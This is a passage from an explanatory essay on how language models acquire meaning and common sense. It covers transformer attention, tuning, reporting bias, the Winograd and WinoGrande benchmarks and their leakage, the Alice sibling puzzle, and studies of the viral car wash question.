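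*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compared six sizes of another open model, Pythia. The versions that predicted text better tended to do better on tests of physical common sense, keeping track of situations and spotting absurdities (a correlation of 0.68). With only six models, the correlation could easily be due to chance.

### How a transformer tells two pens apart

Word2vec gives "pen" one vector, whether it means a playpen, a sheep pen or a fountain pen. A *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind current language models, also starts with a fixed vector but recalculates it for each sentence, so "pen" gets different vectors in "The box was in the pen" and "The ink was in the pen".

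1. The model looks up a starting vector for each word and adds information about the word's position. At this point "pen" has the same vector in both sentences.
2. It multiplies each word's vector by three grids of numbers learned in training. The results are a *query*, which encodes what kind of information would help with this word, a *key*, which encodes what kind the word can offer, and a *value*, which is the information itself.
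3. It compares the query for "pen" with the key of every word so far and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. With *q* for the query, *k*ⱼ for the key of word *j* and *d* for the length of these vectors, the weight of word *j* is

   αⱼ = exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σᵢ exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*)

4. It multiplies each word's value by its weight, adds up the results, and adds the total to the vector for "pen".

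Suppose vectors had only two numbers, the first representing the sense of an enclosure and the second the sense of a writing tool. Suppose also that "pen" started at (1, 1). If "box" has a weight of 0.6 and a value of (2, 0), and the other words contribute nothing, "pen" becomes (2.2, 1). In the other sentence, if "ink" has the same weight and a value of (0, 2), "pen" becomes (1, 2.2). Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody assigns them meanings in advance.

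This procedure is called *attention*. A transformer runs several versions of it in parallel, so that one can track grammar while another tracks what a pronoun refers to. It then repeats this in dozens of layers. By the later layers, the vector for "box" can encode that the box is inside something else.

Transformers help address Bar-Hillel's warning about neighbouring words. "The inkstand was in the pen" and "The pen was in the inkstand" contain the same words, but a transformer can represent them differently because it encodes word order and which object is inside the other. In most chatbots, the model processes each word using only the words before it, so "pen" in the second sentence stays ambiguous until the model reaches "inkstand" and can combine the two.

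Attention explains how a model can use the rest of a passage, but not which knowledge it uses. A model might connect "box" with the playpen because of their sizes, or because toy boxes and playpens often appear in the same texts. The Othello experiment settled this kind of question by changing the model's internal board, and settling it for the word "pen" would require a similar experiment.

### Learning what people want when they ask

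A model that has only been pretrained continues text, and the most likely continuation of a request is not always a helpful answer. If someone types "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?", the model might add "It's been there since Saturday", as someone posting the question on a web forum might.

*Instruction tuning* trains the model further on requests paired with good responses. The model still learns by predicting text, but now the text that follows a request is nearly always an attempt to do what the person wanted. Some of the examples come from real use, and van Duijn and colleagues describe one collection of more than a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. The people who write examples are telling the machine something, as McCarthy recommended, though they give it instances of good behaviour instead of general rules.

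*Preference tuning* trains a language model on people's choices between two replies. In the best-known method, developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which reply people would choose, and then adjust the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. For example, a user might write, "I'm cooking for my girlfriend's parents tonight and I can only make toast." One reply wishes them luck and another suggests an easy pasta dish. The message contains no request, but most people would choose the reply that suggests pasta. Training on many such choices makes the model more likely to treat such remarks as requests for help.

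Pretraining exposes a model to people talking to one another, while the later stages teach it how to respond when somebody is talking to *it*. This difference affects how test results should be interpreted. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* that grammatical skill appears in models trained only to predict words, whereas claims that models can reason about other people's minds are often based on models that had further training. Results from models with further training don't show that ordinary text was enough. Some developers now have a stronger model make the comparisons instead of people, so the information about what people want is second-hand.

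### Context supplied at the time of use

Even good training can't provide a current fact such as whether a particular window is open tonight, so developers supply some context along with the words. A *system prompt* is text that an operator places before the conversation, for instance to state that the model is working at a hotel's reception desk. *Memory* stores facts and past exchanges outside the model and retrieves them when they seem relevant. Many models also accept images, and many can get results from *tools*, such as web search or a program that runs code.

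These cover much of what Firth wanted linguists to take into account:

| Part of Firth's situation | How a model can receive it |
| --- | --- |
| The people taking part | system prompt, memory |
| What they say and do | the conversation so far, video |
| The objects around them | images, files |
| The effects of their words | results from tools, the user's next message |

A timid guest who asks the host, "Don't you feel cold?" is indirectly asking for the window to be closed. An assistant in the house could recognise this request much more easily if, besides the words, it had a camera image of the open window, a thermometer reading of 14 degrees and a note that this guest dislikes asking for things.

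Someone still has to install the camera and write the note, and the model has to interpret what it receives. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models which process images have had trouble with relations as basic as "left of" and "under", and that a large study in 2026 found that many such problems remained. They also say that an agent learns from using tools mostly through text in the current conversation. An agent that deletes a file and then can't open it has learned something about the word "delete", but its permanent knowledge changes only if developers use the episode for further training.

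### Meaning as relations among concepts

Bender and Koller argue that a system that sees only the form of language can't learn meaning. Piantadosi and Hill reply that such a system, which Bender and Koller represent as an octopus, lacks less than it appears to. They interpret the argument as claiming that words get their meanings from the things they refer to, and respond that much of meaning doesn't come from reference.

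Some words, such as "justice" and "wit", have no object to point to. People can also think about an aphid-sized accordion, though none exists, and a perpetual motion machine, which couldn't exist. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people understood both terms before they knew this.

Even for an ordinary object, reference may matter less than it seems. Piantadosi and Hill give the example of a postage stamp. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, or too small to see, or larger than a house for very large parcels. Intelligent ants might use a scent. People recognise all of these as stamps, even though they hadn't considered such cases when they learned the word, because a stamp is roughly something one pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered. According to *conceptual role* theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies largely in its relations to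 "payment", "letter" and "delivery". When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew without being told that they could use them to buy stamps.

Text contains many clues to such relations. If meaning lies in them, knowing that a model learned from text isn't enough to decide whether it has meaning. One has to examine how its internal states relate to one another. In models trained only on text, the representations of colour words are arranged much like colours in human perception. Researchers also gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words in a grid made of text. It correctly used direction words that the examples had left out, even when the researchers rotated the grid, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. The model had apparently learned how the directions relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to match them to a layout.

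But relations also have to support inferences. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that theories of conceptual role have traditionally required this. Some models have failed to make even simple inferences of this kind. After learning in training who a celebrity's parent is, they could not name the celebrity when given the parent. They could do so when the fact was in the conversation, so the problem was how they stored the relation, not whether they could grasp it.

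A larger gap in the reply is that Bender and Koller defined meaning by what speakers intend, not by reference to objects, so the postage stamp example doesn't address their definition. Piantadosi and Hill accept that models lack some knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's words, but argue that models probably have intentions of a sort, because they plan what they write. Later work supports the claim about planning. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, researchers found that it had represented possible rhymes before starting the second line, and that suppressing one of them changed the line. But planning one's own words is different from recognising somebody else's purpose. The better answer on that point is that learning to predict text rewards a model for inferring the writer's purpose.

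Researchers disagree about whether a model trained only on text could understand language. In a 2022 survey of people who work on language processing, about half thought it could, in some non-trivial sense.

### Knowing a language and using it

Part of the disagreement comes from treating language as a single ability. Mahowald and colleagues divide it into formal and functional competence. *Formal competence* is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. For example, English speakers know that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, and that "are" agrees with "keys" in "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table". *Functional competence* is the ability to use language in the world, which draws on reasoning, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation, and understanding other people.

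The distinction is based on research on the brain. A network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people read or listen to sentences but not when they do arithmetic or think about other people's beliefs. Some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still play chess and manage complicated social situations. Mahowald and colleagues concluded that fluent language is poor evidence of thought, and that a model that reasons poorly may still have a good grasp of language. They judged models' formal competence in English to be close to human and their functional competence patchy, and suggested that machines might need separate parts for the two, as people do.

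Their examples of functional failure are now out of date, especially in mathematics, where models have improved enormously. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have examined whether the division holds inside the models. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) searched five models for the *circuit* behind each of ten tasks, meaning the smallest part of the model that can still do the task with everything else disabled. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with those for functional tasks, but they also overlapped little with one another, so the models had no single language network like the brain's. There was still a partial division, because a circuit for one formal task could do other formal tasks better than functional ones.

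*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a study that used another method and got a result closer to what is found in the brain. The study searched 18 models with a test neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. It found units that respond selectively to language, and disabling them harmed the models' language far more than disabling random units did.

In *What does it mean to understand language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to people. They argue that the brain's language system achieves only a shallow understanding, based on how people talk about things. It responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog. Deeper understanding requires it to pass information to regions that model places, objects and other minds, though they have clear evidence of this only for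 the regions that model other minds. Three of the four also worked on the 2023 paper, and they now call the boundary between the two kinds of competence "somewhat elusive", because patterns in language contain so much knowledge of the world.

The words "a" and "the" blur the boundary between grammar and context, because a speaker who says "the dog" usually expects the listener to know which dog. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) found that models trained on about as much language as a child hears did not show the command of these words that children have by the age of two or three. Only some models trained on far more text did. Models that were good at predicting which of the two words comes next did not always use them properly in conversation.

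A system that learns from text may still be able to acquire functional competence. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that language models have already shown that strong inference can arise through language alone. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) expects models to do well where the relevant context is textual, and less well where people rely on a lifetime of using language with their bodies and with other people. Mahowald and colleagues also left the possibility open, since people learn much of what they know through language. They thought the limit would depend on how much information the text contains, and worried particularly about common sense, which people seldom write down.

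## Whether text teaches what people leave unsaid

If people seldom write down what everybody knows, text should be a poor place to learn common sense. It could even mislead a learner, because what people write about is often unusual. How often people mention something is a bad guide to how often it happens, a distortion researchers call *reporting bias*.

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured reporting bias by counting phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". Writers mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although motorcycles were about 650 times as likely as planes to crash per mile travelled in the United States. Hand-written collections of facts can have the same fault. Lenat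 recalled that Cyc once concluded that everybody born before 1900 was famous, because its records included only famous people from that time.

Gordon and Van Durme use Grice's maxim of Quantity to explain part of why people leave things unsaid. Calling someone "the man with two legs" doesn't help a listener pick him out the way "the man with one leg" does. People also write about what they care about, so a report on a forest fire gives the number of houses destroyed but doesn't mention the chipmunks.

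But writers who never state a fact may still reveal that they take it for granted. Gordon and Van Durme give examples:

| Sentence | What it gives away |
| --- | --- |
| "Both my legs hurt." | People normally have two legs. |
| "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break." | A dropped glass often breaks. |
| "I hadn't slept in days." | People normally sleep at least once a day. |
| "The tree had no branches." | Trees usually have branches. |

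Similarly, anyone who writes "I drove to the car wash, but it was closed" reveals something about how cars get washed. In 2013 a program had to search for such constructions one kind at a time. A language model can in principle learn from all of them, because the fact that glasses break helps predict the words after "I dropped the glass, but".

### What language models made of biased text

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated the experiment with the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They had the models complete phrases such as "The person is", and compared the probability of each verb with published figures for how often people do that action in a lifetime. The models estimated blinking and eating better than the raw text counts did, but overestimated rare events such as dying even more. Overall, the models were further from reality,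 scoring between 3.08 and 3.77 on a measure where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 2.94 for the raw counts.

This test can understate what the models have learned, because they are trained to predict what people write. People rarely write "The person is breathing", so even a model that had learned that everyone breathes should give "breathing" a low probability. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that these probabilities don't represent frequencies. They also had models continue short stories, which is a fairer test. After "The man turned on the faucet. As a result," the original GPT produced "the water started running in a steady stream", but the largest version of GPT-2 produced "the man's blood was sprayed everywhere".

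Other researchers tested colour, because many objects have a typical colour that writers leave out. In the Wikipedia sentences that Shwartz and Choi collected, bananas were most often described as "green". *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that language models' answers about colour followed the text more closely than they followed human judgements, and that models did worst on objects with a single typical colour. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues tested two much larger models, Google's PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-3. They concluded that very large models trained on language alone can overcome at least this kind of reporting bias.

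People who must rely on language show the bias too. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes research in which blind people's beliefs about animal colours matched the inadequate information in what sighted people say.

A model can also learn a fact without applying it to every case it covers. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) found that models built on RoBERTa might treat "a person breathing" as highly plausible and "a dentist breathing" as implausible. People can infer that dentists breathe without having read it. RoBERTa dates from 2019, but the example shows why knowing a list of facts is weak evidence of common sense.

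Models that learn from captioned pictures have had more trouble. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, point out that someone captioning a photograph will write "a cat and a dog", and not that the cat is to the left of the dog or that there are no parrots. They estimate that only 0.1 per cent of the roughly two billion captions in the LAION collection describe where one thing is relative to another. When they tested CLIP models of several sizes trained on LAION, the models chose the right spatial description only 26 to 31 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help either.

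The title of their paper overstates their results. Some models from 2024, such as Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored above 95 per cent on the spatial test, but their training data are secret, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether scale or special data made the difference. Negation remained difficult. OpenAI's o1 did best, with 65 per cent, and GPT-4o scored 22 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. Captions may also be an unusually bad source, because they are short and seldom tell stories in which somebody's expectations turn out to be wrong.

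### The Winograd schema

Completing "The person is" shows little about whether a system can use unstated knowledge to interpret a sentence. For most of the 2010s, the best-known test of that ability was a pronoun puzzle that Hector Levesque proposed in 2010. He named it after Winograd and modeled it on Winograd's example, in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit either "because they *feared* violence" or "because they *advocated* violence".

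Changing that one word makes "they" refer to the demonstrators instead of the councilmen. The grammar stays the same, so the difference has to come from what readers know about permits. Officials have a reason to refuse a permit if they fear violence or if the marchers call for it, but it would be odd for officials to refuse one because they themselves favoured violence.

A *Winograd schema* is a minimal pair like this one, in which changing a word or two changes what the pronoun refers to. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount how Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern developed the idea into a test, and why they expected statistical methods to fail. The system being tested sees only one sentence of each pair, chosen at random. If it always picks the noun nearest the pronoun, it gives the same answer for both sentences, so it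 will be right half the time, no better than chance. The same is true of any clue that doesn't depend on the words that change.

The designers also had to make sure the changed word didn't give the answer away by itself. They ruled out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", with "carcinogenic" as the alternative, because pills can't be pregnant. They also ruled out a sentence in which a racing car zooms past a school bus because "it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. They suggested checking for such associations by comparing the number of Google search results. Kocijan and colleagues now call this measure of frequency "much too simple a notion". It resembles the counting of neighbouring words that caused Google Translate's mistake with the electrician and the telephone. A language model that represents whole passages can pick up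 much subtler regularities.

Good schemas are hard to write. Davis wrote most of them in the summer of 2010, at about three an hour. He abandoned "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite [foolish/worthless]" because "foolish mistake" is a common phrase. The standard collection has only 273 sentences. In one study of 143 schemas, people answered 92 per cent of the questions correctly.

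### From guessing to human scores

Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, warned Davis in an email in February 2011 that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" but no understanding. For several years, not even those techniques appeared. In the qualifying round of the only contest, held in 2016, six systems attempted 60 pronoun problems taken mostly from published writing. The best got 58 per cent right and the others did no better than chance, so the contest never reached the schemas.

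Language models then improved quickly. Vid Kocijan reached 72.5 per cent in May 2019 by training BERT further on pronoun problems. By November another group had reached 90.1 per cent.

That second group, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues, did not believe that their system had common sense, and they had built a harder test called *WinoGrande*. Paid workers on the internet wrote about 44,000 sentences, each with a blank to fill from two options, and the researchers filtered them by computer to remove those that word association could solve:

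1. RoBERTa converted each sentence into a vector.
2. The computer trained many very simple classifiers, each on a random part of the collection, to predict the answers from the vectors.
3. It discarded sentences that more than three quarters of the classifiers got right, since anything so simple was probably exploiting a superficial pattern. For example, advanced rock climbing goes with "strong" more than with "weak".
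4. It repeated the process on what remained, until 12,282 sentences were left.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The human figure for the original schemas comes from the study of 143 of them.

| Date | System | Winograd schemas | WinoGrande |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Language models built for the task | 63.7 | – |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7 | – |
| May 2019 | BERT, with further training on pronouns | 72.5 | – |
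| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with further training on WinoGrande | 90.1 | 79.1 |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no further training | 88.3 | 77.7 |
| 2021 | Unicorn, with further training on several tests | – | 91.3 |
| | People | 92 | 94 |

So WinoGrande lasted about two years. The filter had also damaged it by discarding sentences one at a time, which often removed one half of a pair and left the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56 per cent of the remaining sentences had no twin. Without the twin, irrelevant clues may not cancel out. In one remaining sentence, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the question is which of them "had terrible nerves recently". The association between anxiety and nerves is enough to answer it.

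Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Morgenstern, conclude that their own test was natural for people and easy to mark but did not adequately test commonsense reasoning. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to resolve the test's pronouns because people seem to use it, and they now think that assumption was a mistake. They suggest that future tests should have a system read a long document and answer in its own words, or let an examiner question it interactively.

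Their criticism of the test is convincing. They also claim there is little evidence that language models can reason consistently with common sense, but that claim rests partly on the failures of GPT-3 and other systems of that time. If a test can be passed without common sense, a pass doesn't show whether a system has it.

### Leaks and associations

A model can pass without common sense if the answers were in its training text. The schemas have been on the web for more than a decade, and *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found 58 per cent of them in RedPajama, a public collection of training text, and about 30 per cent in another, The Pile. RedPajama contained only 22 of the 1,267 WinoGrande sentences that researchers usually test on, mostly because academic papers had quoted them, and The Pile contained none.

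Seeing a sentence in training seems to help with that sentence and little else. *Hubble* (2025), which introduced a set of models for studying memorisation, planted one sentence from each of a number of WinoGrande pairs in the training text. What the models learned did not carry over to the other sentence in the pair. A test that requires both answers in a pair to be right would therefore catch much of this memorising.

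Word association also accounts for some of the successes. Kocijan and colleagues report that simple statistics can solve 37 of the 273 original sentences, or 14 per cent. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs far more often than trees. A system that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing alone and still far below 90.

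Gevers and colleagues looked for other shortcuts by rewording WinoGrande so that the blank always came last. In the same way, "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too large" might become "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase, and the thing that is too large is the ___". The meaning is the same, so a system that understands the original should also understand the new version. They also reworded 100 of the original Winograd sentences. Every model did worse on the reworded WinoGrande, as these four examples show (in per cent, where guessing gives 50):

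| Model | WinoGrande | Reworded | Winograd schemas | Reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B | 78 | 70 | 88 | 66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74 | 68 | 86 | 58 |
| OPT 66B | 69 | 58 | 82 | 58 |
| Pythia 12B | 63 | 52 | 79 | 49 |

The larger drops in score on the original schemas are what one would expect if the models had memorised them. But leaked test sentences can't explain every drop. Pythia was trained on The Pile, which contained none of the WinoGrande sentences, and its score still fell by 11 points.

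A change in scoring may explain part of the remaining drop. For the original sentences, Gevers and colleagues put each option in the blank and compared the probabilities the model gave to the words that followed, such as "is too large". In the reworded sentences nothing follows the blank, so they compared the probabilities of "trophy" and "suitcase" themselves. They consider this the better measure and say that the change could account for the drop. But a model may give "suitcase" a higher probability merely because it is the more common word. The experiment would be more convincing if both versions had used the same scoring.

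All these models were old or small by 2025. GPT-4 had already scored 87.5 per cent on WinoGrande in 2023, after seeing a few examples, but Gevers and colleagues did not test it on the reworded version. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a similar experiment on six newer models, including DeepSeek-R1, using exam questions on general knowledge. Most models lost accuracy when the questions referred to their subject indirectly, and the average loss was 20 percentage points in law and ethics. This is better evidence that rewording still matters, but the questions test textbook knowledge, which writers do state.

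### Alice's brother

A simpler puzzle, which became well known in 2024, depends on a fact that hardly anyone would say aloud. If Alice has N brothers and M sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also her brother's sister. The first paper on the puzzle, *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), had "Complete Reasoning Breakdown" in its title. The journal version, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), makes a more careful claim and adds newer models.

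Of the models from before mid-2024, GPT-4o did best, with an average of 59 per cent, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 51 and GPT-4 with 48. Many others scored close to zero. GPT-4 was nearly always right for one choice of N and M and nearly always wrong for another, although the numbers make no difference to the reasoning.

Nezhurina and colleagues checked whether the models failed because they couldn't handle family relations or arithmetic. They kept the description of the family and changed the question to "How many girls are there in total?" The answer is still M + 1, but the new wording makes it clear that all the girls should be counted, including Alice. Models that had failed the original did well, and their results no longer varied much with the numbers used. So the models could add one and could tell that Alice was a girl, but they failed to work out that the question about her brother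 required counting her as one of his sisters.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month after the puzzle became public, solved it almost every time. It also solved a version with Bob in place of Alice, but its score collapsed on a closely related version with both Alice and Bob, which had not been public before the release. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original puzzle had leaked into the model's training data. To show that this could have happened, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original puzzle, and it showed the same pattern of success and failure.

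Models that reason in writing before they answer did much better. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 was right 59 per cent of the time, though its score still varied widely when the numbers in the problem changed. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 94 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems but almost zero on this one. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70 per cent on three of the harder versions, and their scores varied little. Leaks might have helped them too, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in their training data.

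The newest of these models date from January 2025, and models have become far better at mathematics since, so the low scores are poor evidence about current ones. On a task closer to the Winograd schemas, choosing the sense of a word in context, the best model that Philippov and colleagues tested in 2026 was rarely wrong. The method has lasted better than the scores. A puzzle may be useless for testing the next model after a month in public, but a new version is easy to write.

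Porada raises another doubt about Winograd schemas, which would remain even if none had leaked. Systems that get better at these specially written puzzles don't necessarily get better at working out what pronouns refer to in ordinary text. A high score therefore shows a narrower skill than the schemas' designers hoped.

### How hand-written knowledge fared

Most of the systems that did no better than chance in the 2016 contest used everyday knowledge that people had written down. The schemas should have suited the view that people must do this for computers. Supporters of that view helped to design them, and each schema depends on a fact that somebody could state, such as that a thing won't fit into a container smaller than itself. But the systems' builders had entered the knowledge that the published examples required, and the contest used new examples.

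In 2019, Arpit Sharma's reasoning program solved 84 per cent of the schemas when people translated the sentences into logic and supplied the relevant knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when another program did the translating. The logic worked, but only after a person had picked out the few facts that mattered, which Bar-Hillel had said no program could do. The first system to beat chance on the whole collection, in 2018, followed hand-written rules but searched the web for its knowledge, and solved 57 per cent.

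Adding written facts to a language model made little difference either. In 2019, a system built on BERT that also used ConceptNet scored 75.5 per cent, while another BERT system without ConceptNet scored 75.1. The comparison is rough because the systems differed in other ways. RoBERTa's 90 per cent did depend on the thousands of sentences that paid workers had written for WinoGrande, but GPT-3 came within two points of it without such training.

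Nobody knows exactly how much leaks and associations inflated these scores. But Llama 2 70B correctly answered 79 per cent of a sample from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers have never been public. Text evidently teaches a good deal of what people leave unsaid, so the claim that a machine can get such knowledge only if somebody writes it down is wrong, at least for the sort of knowledge that schemas test.

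Recent work by Kamath and colleagues supports a more modest version of the claim. They paid people to caption 100 photographs. Under the instructions from a standard collection, only two captions mentioned something absent and only two mentioned what came before or after the moment in the picture. When the instructions asked for these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Training one model on data with more counting in it raised its score on a counting test from 50 to 54 per cent, while the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 51. The gain is small, and asking for one kind of information did not bring out the others, so someone first had to notice what the captions lacked.

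## Whether models act on unstated conditions

People who know that a car wash needs a car can still forget it when giving advice. Language models could have the same trouble, so showing that a model has learned an everyday fact doesn't show that it will use that fact. Researchers have studied this most closely with the car wash question, which spread across social media after a Mastodon post on 15 February 2026. The post showed answers from four chat assistants, all of which recommended walking to the car wash.

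### The 53-model test

Four days later, Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reported putting the question to 53 models through a service run by the company Opper. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason, with no other instructions. Only 11 chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times:

| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models |
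| --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

The five models that always answered correctly were Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Most wrong answers gave the same two reasons: 50 metres is a short distance, and walking saves fuel.

Some correct answers came with worse reasoning than the incorrect ones. Perplexity's Sonar first answered "drive", explaining that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten repeats, it gave the same explanation but answered "walk" every time.

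The data company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people with the same two options, and 71.5 per cent chose "drive". Wunderlich writes that people did better than 48 of the 53 models, but seven models scored 80 or 100 per cent in the test's results, so the correct number is 46. GPT-5 did about as well as people, with seven right answers out of ten. The human figure is lower than most people would guess. Some of those who chose "walk" may have rushed through the online poll without reading the question properly, and others may have understood it differently.

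### Whether the question is fair

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that some social media users blamed the question, and one called it a "stupid and unclear example". Grice's theory offers a more careful version of this complaint. A cooperative speaker doesn't ask a question with an obvious answer, so somebody who asks whether to walk or drive presumably thinks that walking would work. This suggests that the car is already at the car wash, in which case "walk" is good advice.

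Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, which makes sense if the car is already there. Wunderlich treats this answer as a blunder on the grounds that the car is at home, but the question doesn't give the car's location.

Jo tested the objection by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of several conditions. Given only the question, it never recommended driving. When the prompt also gave the car's model, location and parking status, it recommended driving in only 30 per cent of runs. If the main problem had been doubt about where the car was, this information should have removed most of the errors.

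Another prompt used the STAR framework, in which the model sets out the situation, task, action and result before answering. The prompt did not include where the car was, yet the score rose to 85 per cent. Adding the details about the car raised it to 95 per cent.

The reasons that models gave also count against the objection, because they were about fuel and fitness and hardly ever about a car that was already there. So the oddness of the question may explain a few answers, but not the general failure.

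Another explanation, from IBM's Chris Hay, is that the models that fail are typically small or have their "thinking" mode switched off. This fits the failure of Grok's non-reasoning version, but not the results of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model that was right every time, or Kimi K2 Thinking, which was right twice in ten attempts.

### Saying "drive" out of habit

A right answer is also hard to interpret. One model might answer "drive" because it inferred that the car must be at the car wash, and another because driving is usually the safe choice when people ask whether to walk or drive. To tell them apart, one can ask whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. Only the first model would change its answer to "walk".

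Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, built three experiments on comparisons of this kind. In the revised version of the paper, the first experiment varies the distance. Seven models with publicly available weights had to answer immediately, without any written reasoning, and the researchers read off the probability of each answer. The score for a distance *d* was

*s*(*d*) = log *P*(walk) − log *P*(drive)

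so a score above zero favours walking. They calculated it for 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for a trip to have the car washed and for a trip to buy coffee.

For coffee, the score should start high and fall as the distance grows. For the car wash, a model whose decision depended on the need for the car would score below zero at every distance. None of the seven models did this consistently for the right reason. In all of them the car wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve, but lower, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. Three of the models show the pattern:

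| Model | Coffee, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Coffee, first distance favouring driving | Car wash, first distance favouring driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B's score of +4.9 means that it favoured walking to a car wash 10 metres away by odds of more than 100 to 1. The purpose of the trip affected the score, which was even higher when the trip was for coffee. But the purpose only partly offset the effect of the short distance, when it alone should have determined the answer.

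GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to prefer driving on the car wash question. It only weakly preferred walking even to get coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift toward driving was enough to change its answer. Testing it only on the car wash question would have suggested that it understood why the car was needed. In Wunderlich's test, which required models to give a reason, it chose "drive" once in ten attempts.

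Li and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the question. Changing the distance moved every model towards driving, while changing the words about washing the car had smaller and less consistent effects. A listener like the one Grice described would give the purpose more weight than the distance.

A condition that only shifts the curve can still be enough for a model to answer correctly. When the choice was whether to carry a heavy purchase home, most of the models tested gave the right answer at every distance because the object's weight lowered the score so much.

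### Which conditions are hardest

The second experiment tested 14 models on 500 prompts to find out how widespread the problem was. Each scenario had a tempting feature, such as a short distance or a low price, and an unstated condition that ruled out the tempting choice. Li and colleagues sorted the conditions into five families.

| What must be true | Example of a violation | Average accuracy (per cent) |
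| --- | --- | --- |
| An object is at the destination | walking to the car wash | 61.5 |
| The method can do the job | carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0 |
| The preconditions hold | driving on a flat tyre | 93.3 |
| The place offers the service | tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9 |
| The steps and times are right | going to a shop that is closed | 81.7 |

Conditions about an object's presence were the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-5.4 scored 60.6 per cent on them and Llama 4 Scout 29.4 per cent, though Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.1 per cent. Models also did worse when a misleading cue was stronger. Across a set of 19 scenarios, average accuracy was 70.0 per cent with a strong cue, such as a car wash "literally 50 meters from my front door", and 84.3 per cent with a weak one, such as a car wash two miles away.

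The 500 prompts included versions without the condition, and most models did worse on these, which suggests that some of their correct answers came from caution. But those versions also differed from the originals in other ways. One original was about washing a car before a road trip, and its rewrite was about buying a gift card for a friend's birthday. Li and colleagues checked 100 such pairs and found only four close enough to count as minimal pairs.

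### A hundred minimal pairs

The third experiment used 100 pairs of scenarios that differed by only a few words. One pair differed only in whether the object was a couch, which is too heavy to carry, or a lamp. Five trained raters judged each version. A pair stayed in the test only if at least four raters agreed on what to do in each version and the change reversed their answer. The car wash scenario about the road trip was among 15 that failed these checks even after a rewrite, which gives some support to the complaint that the question is unclear.

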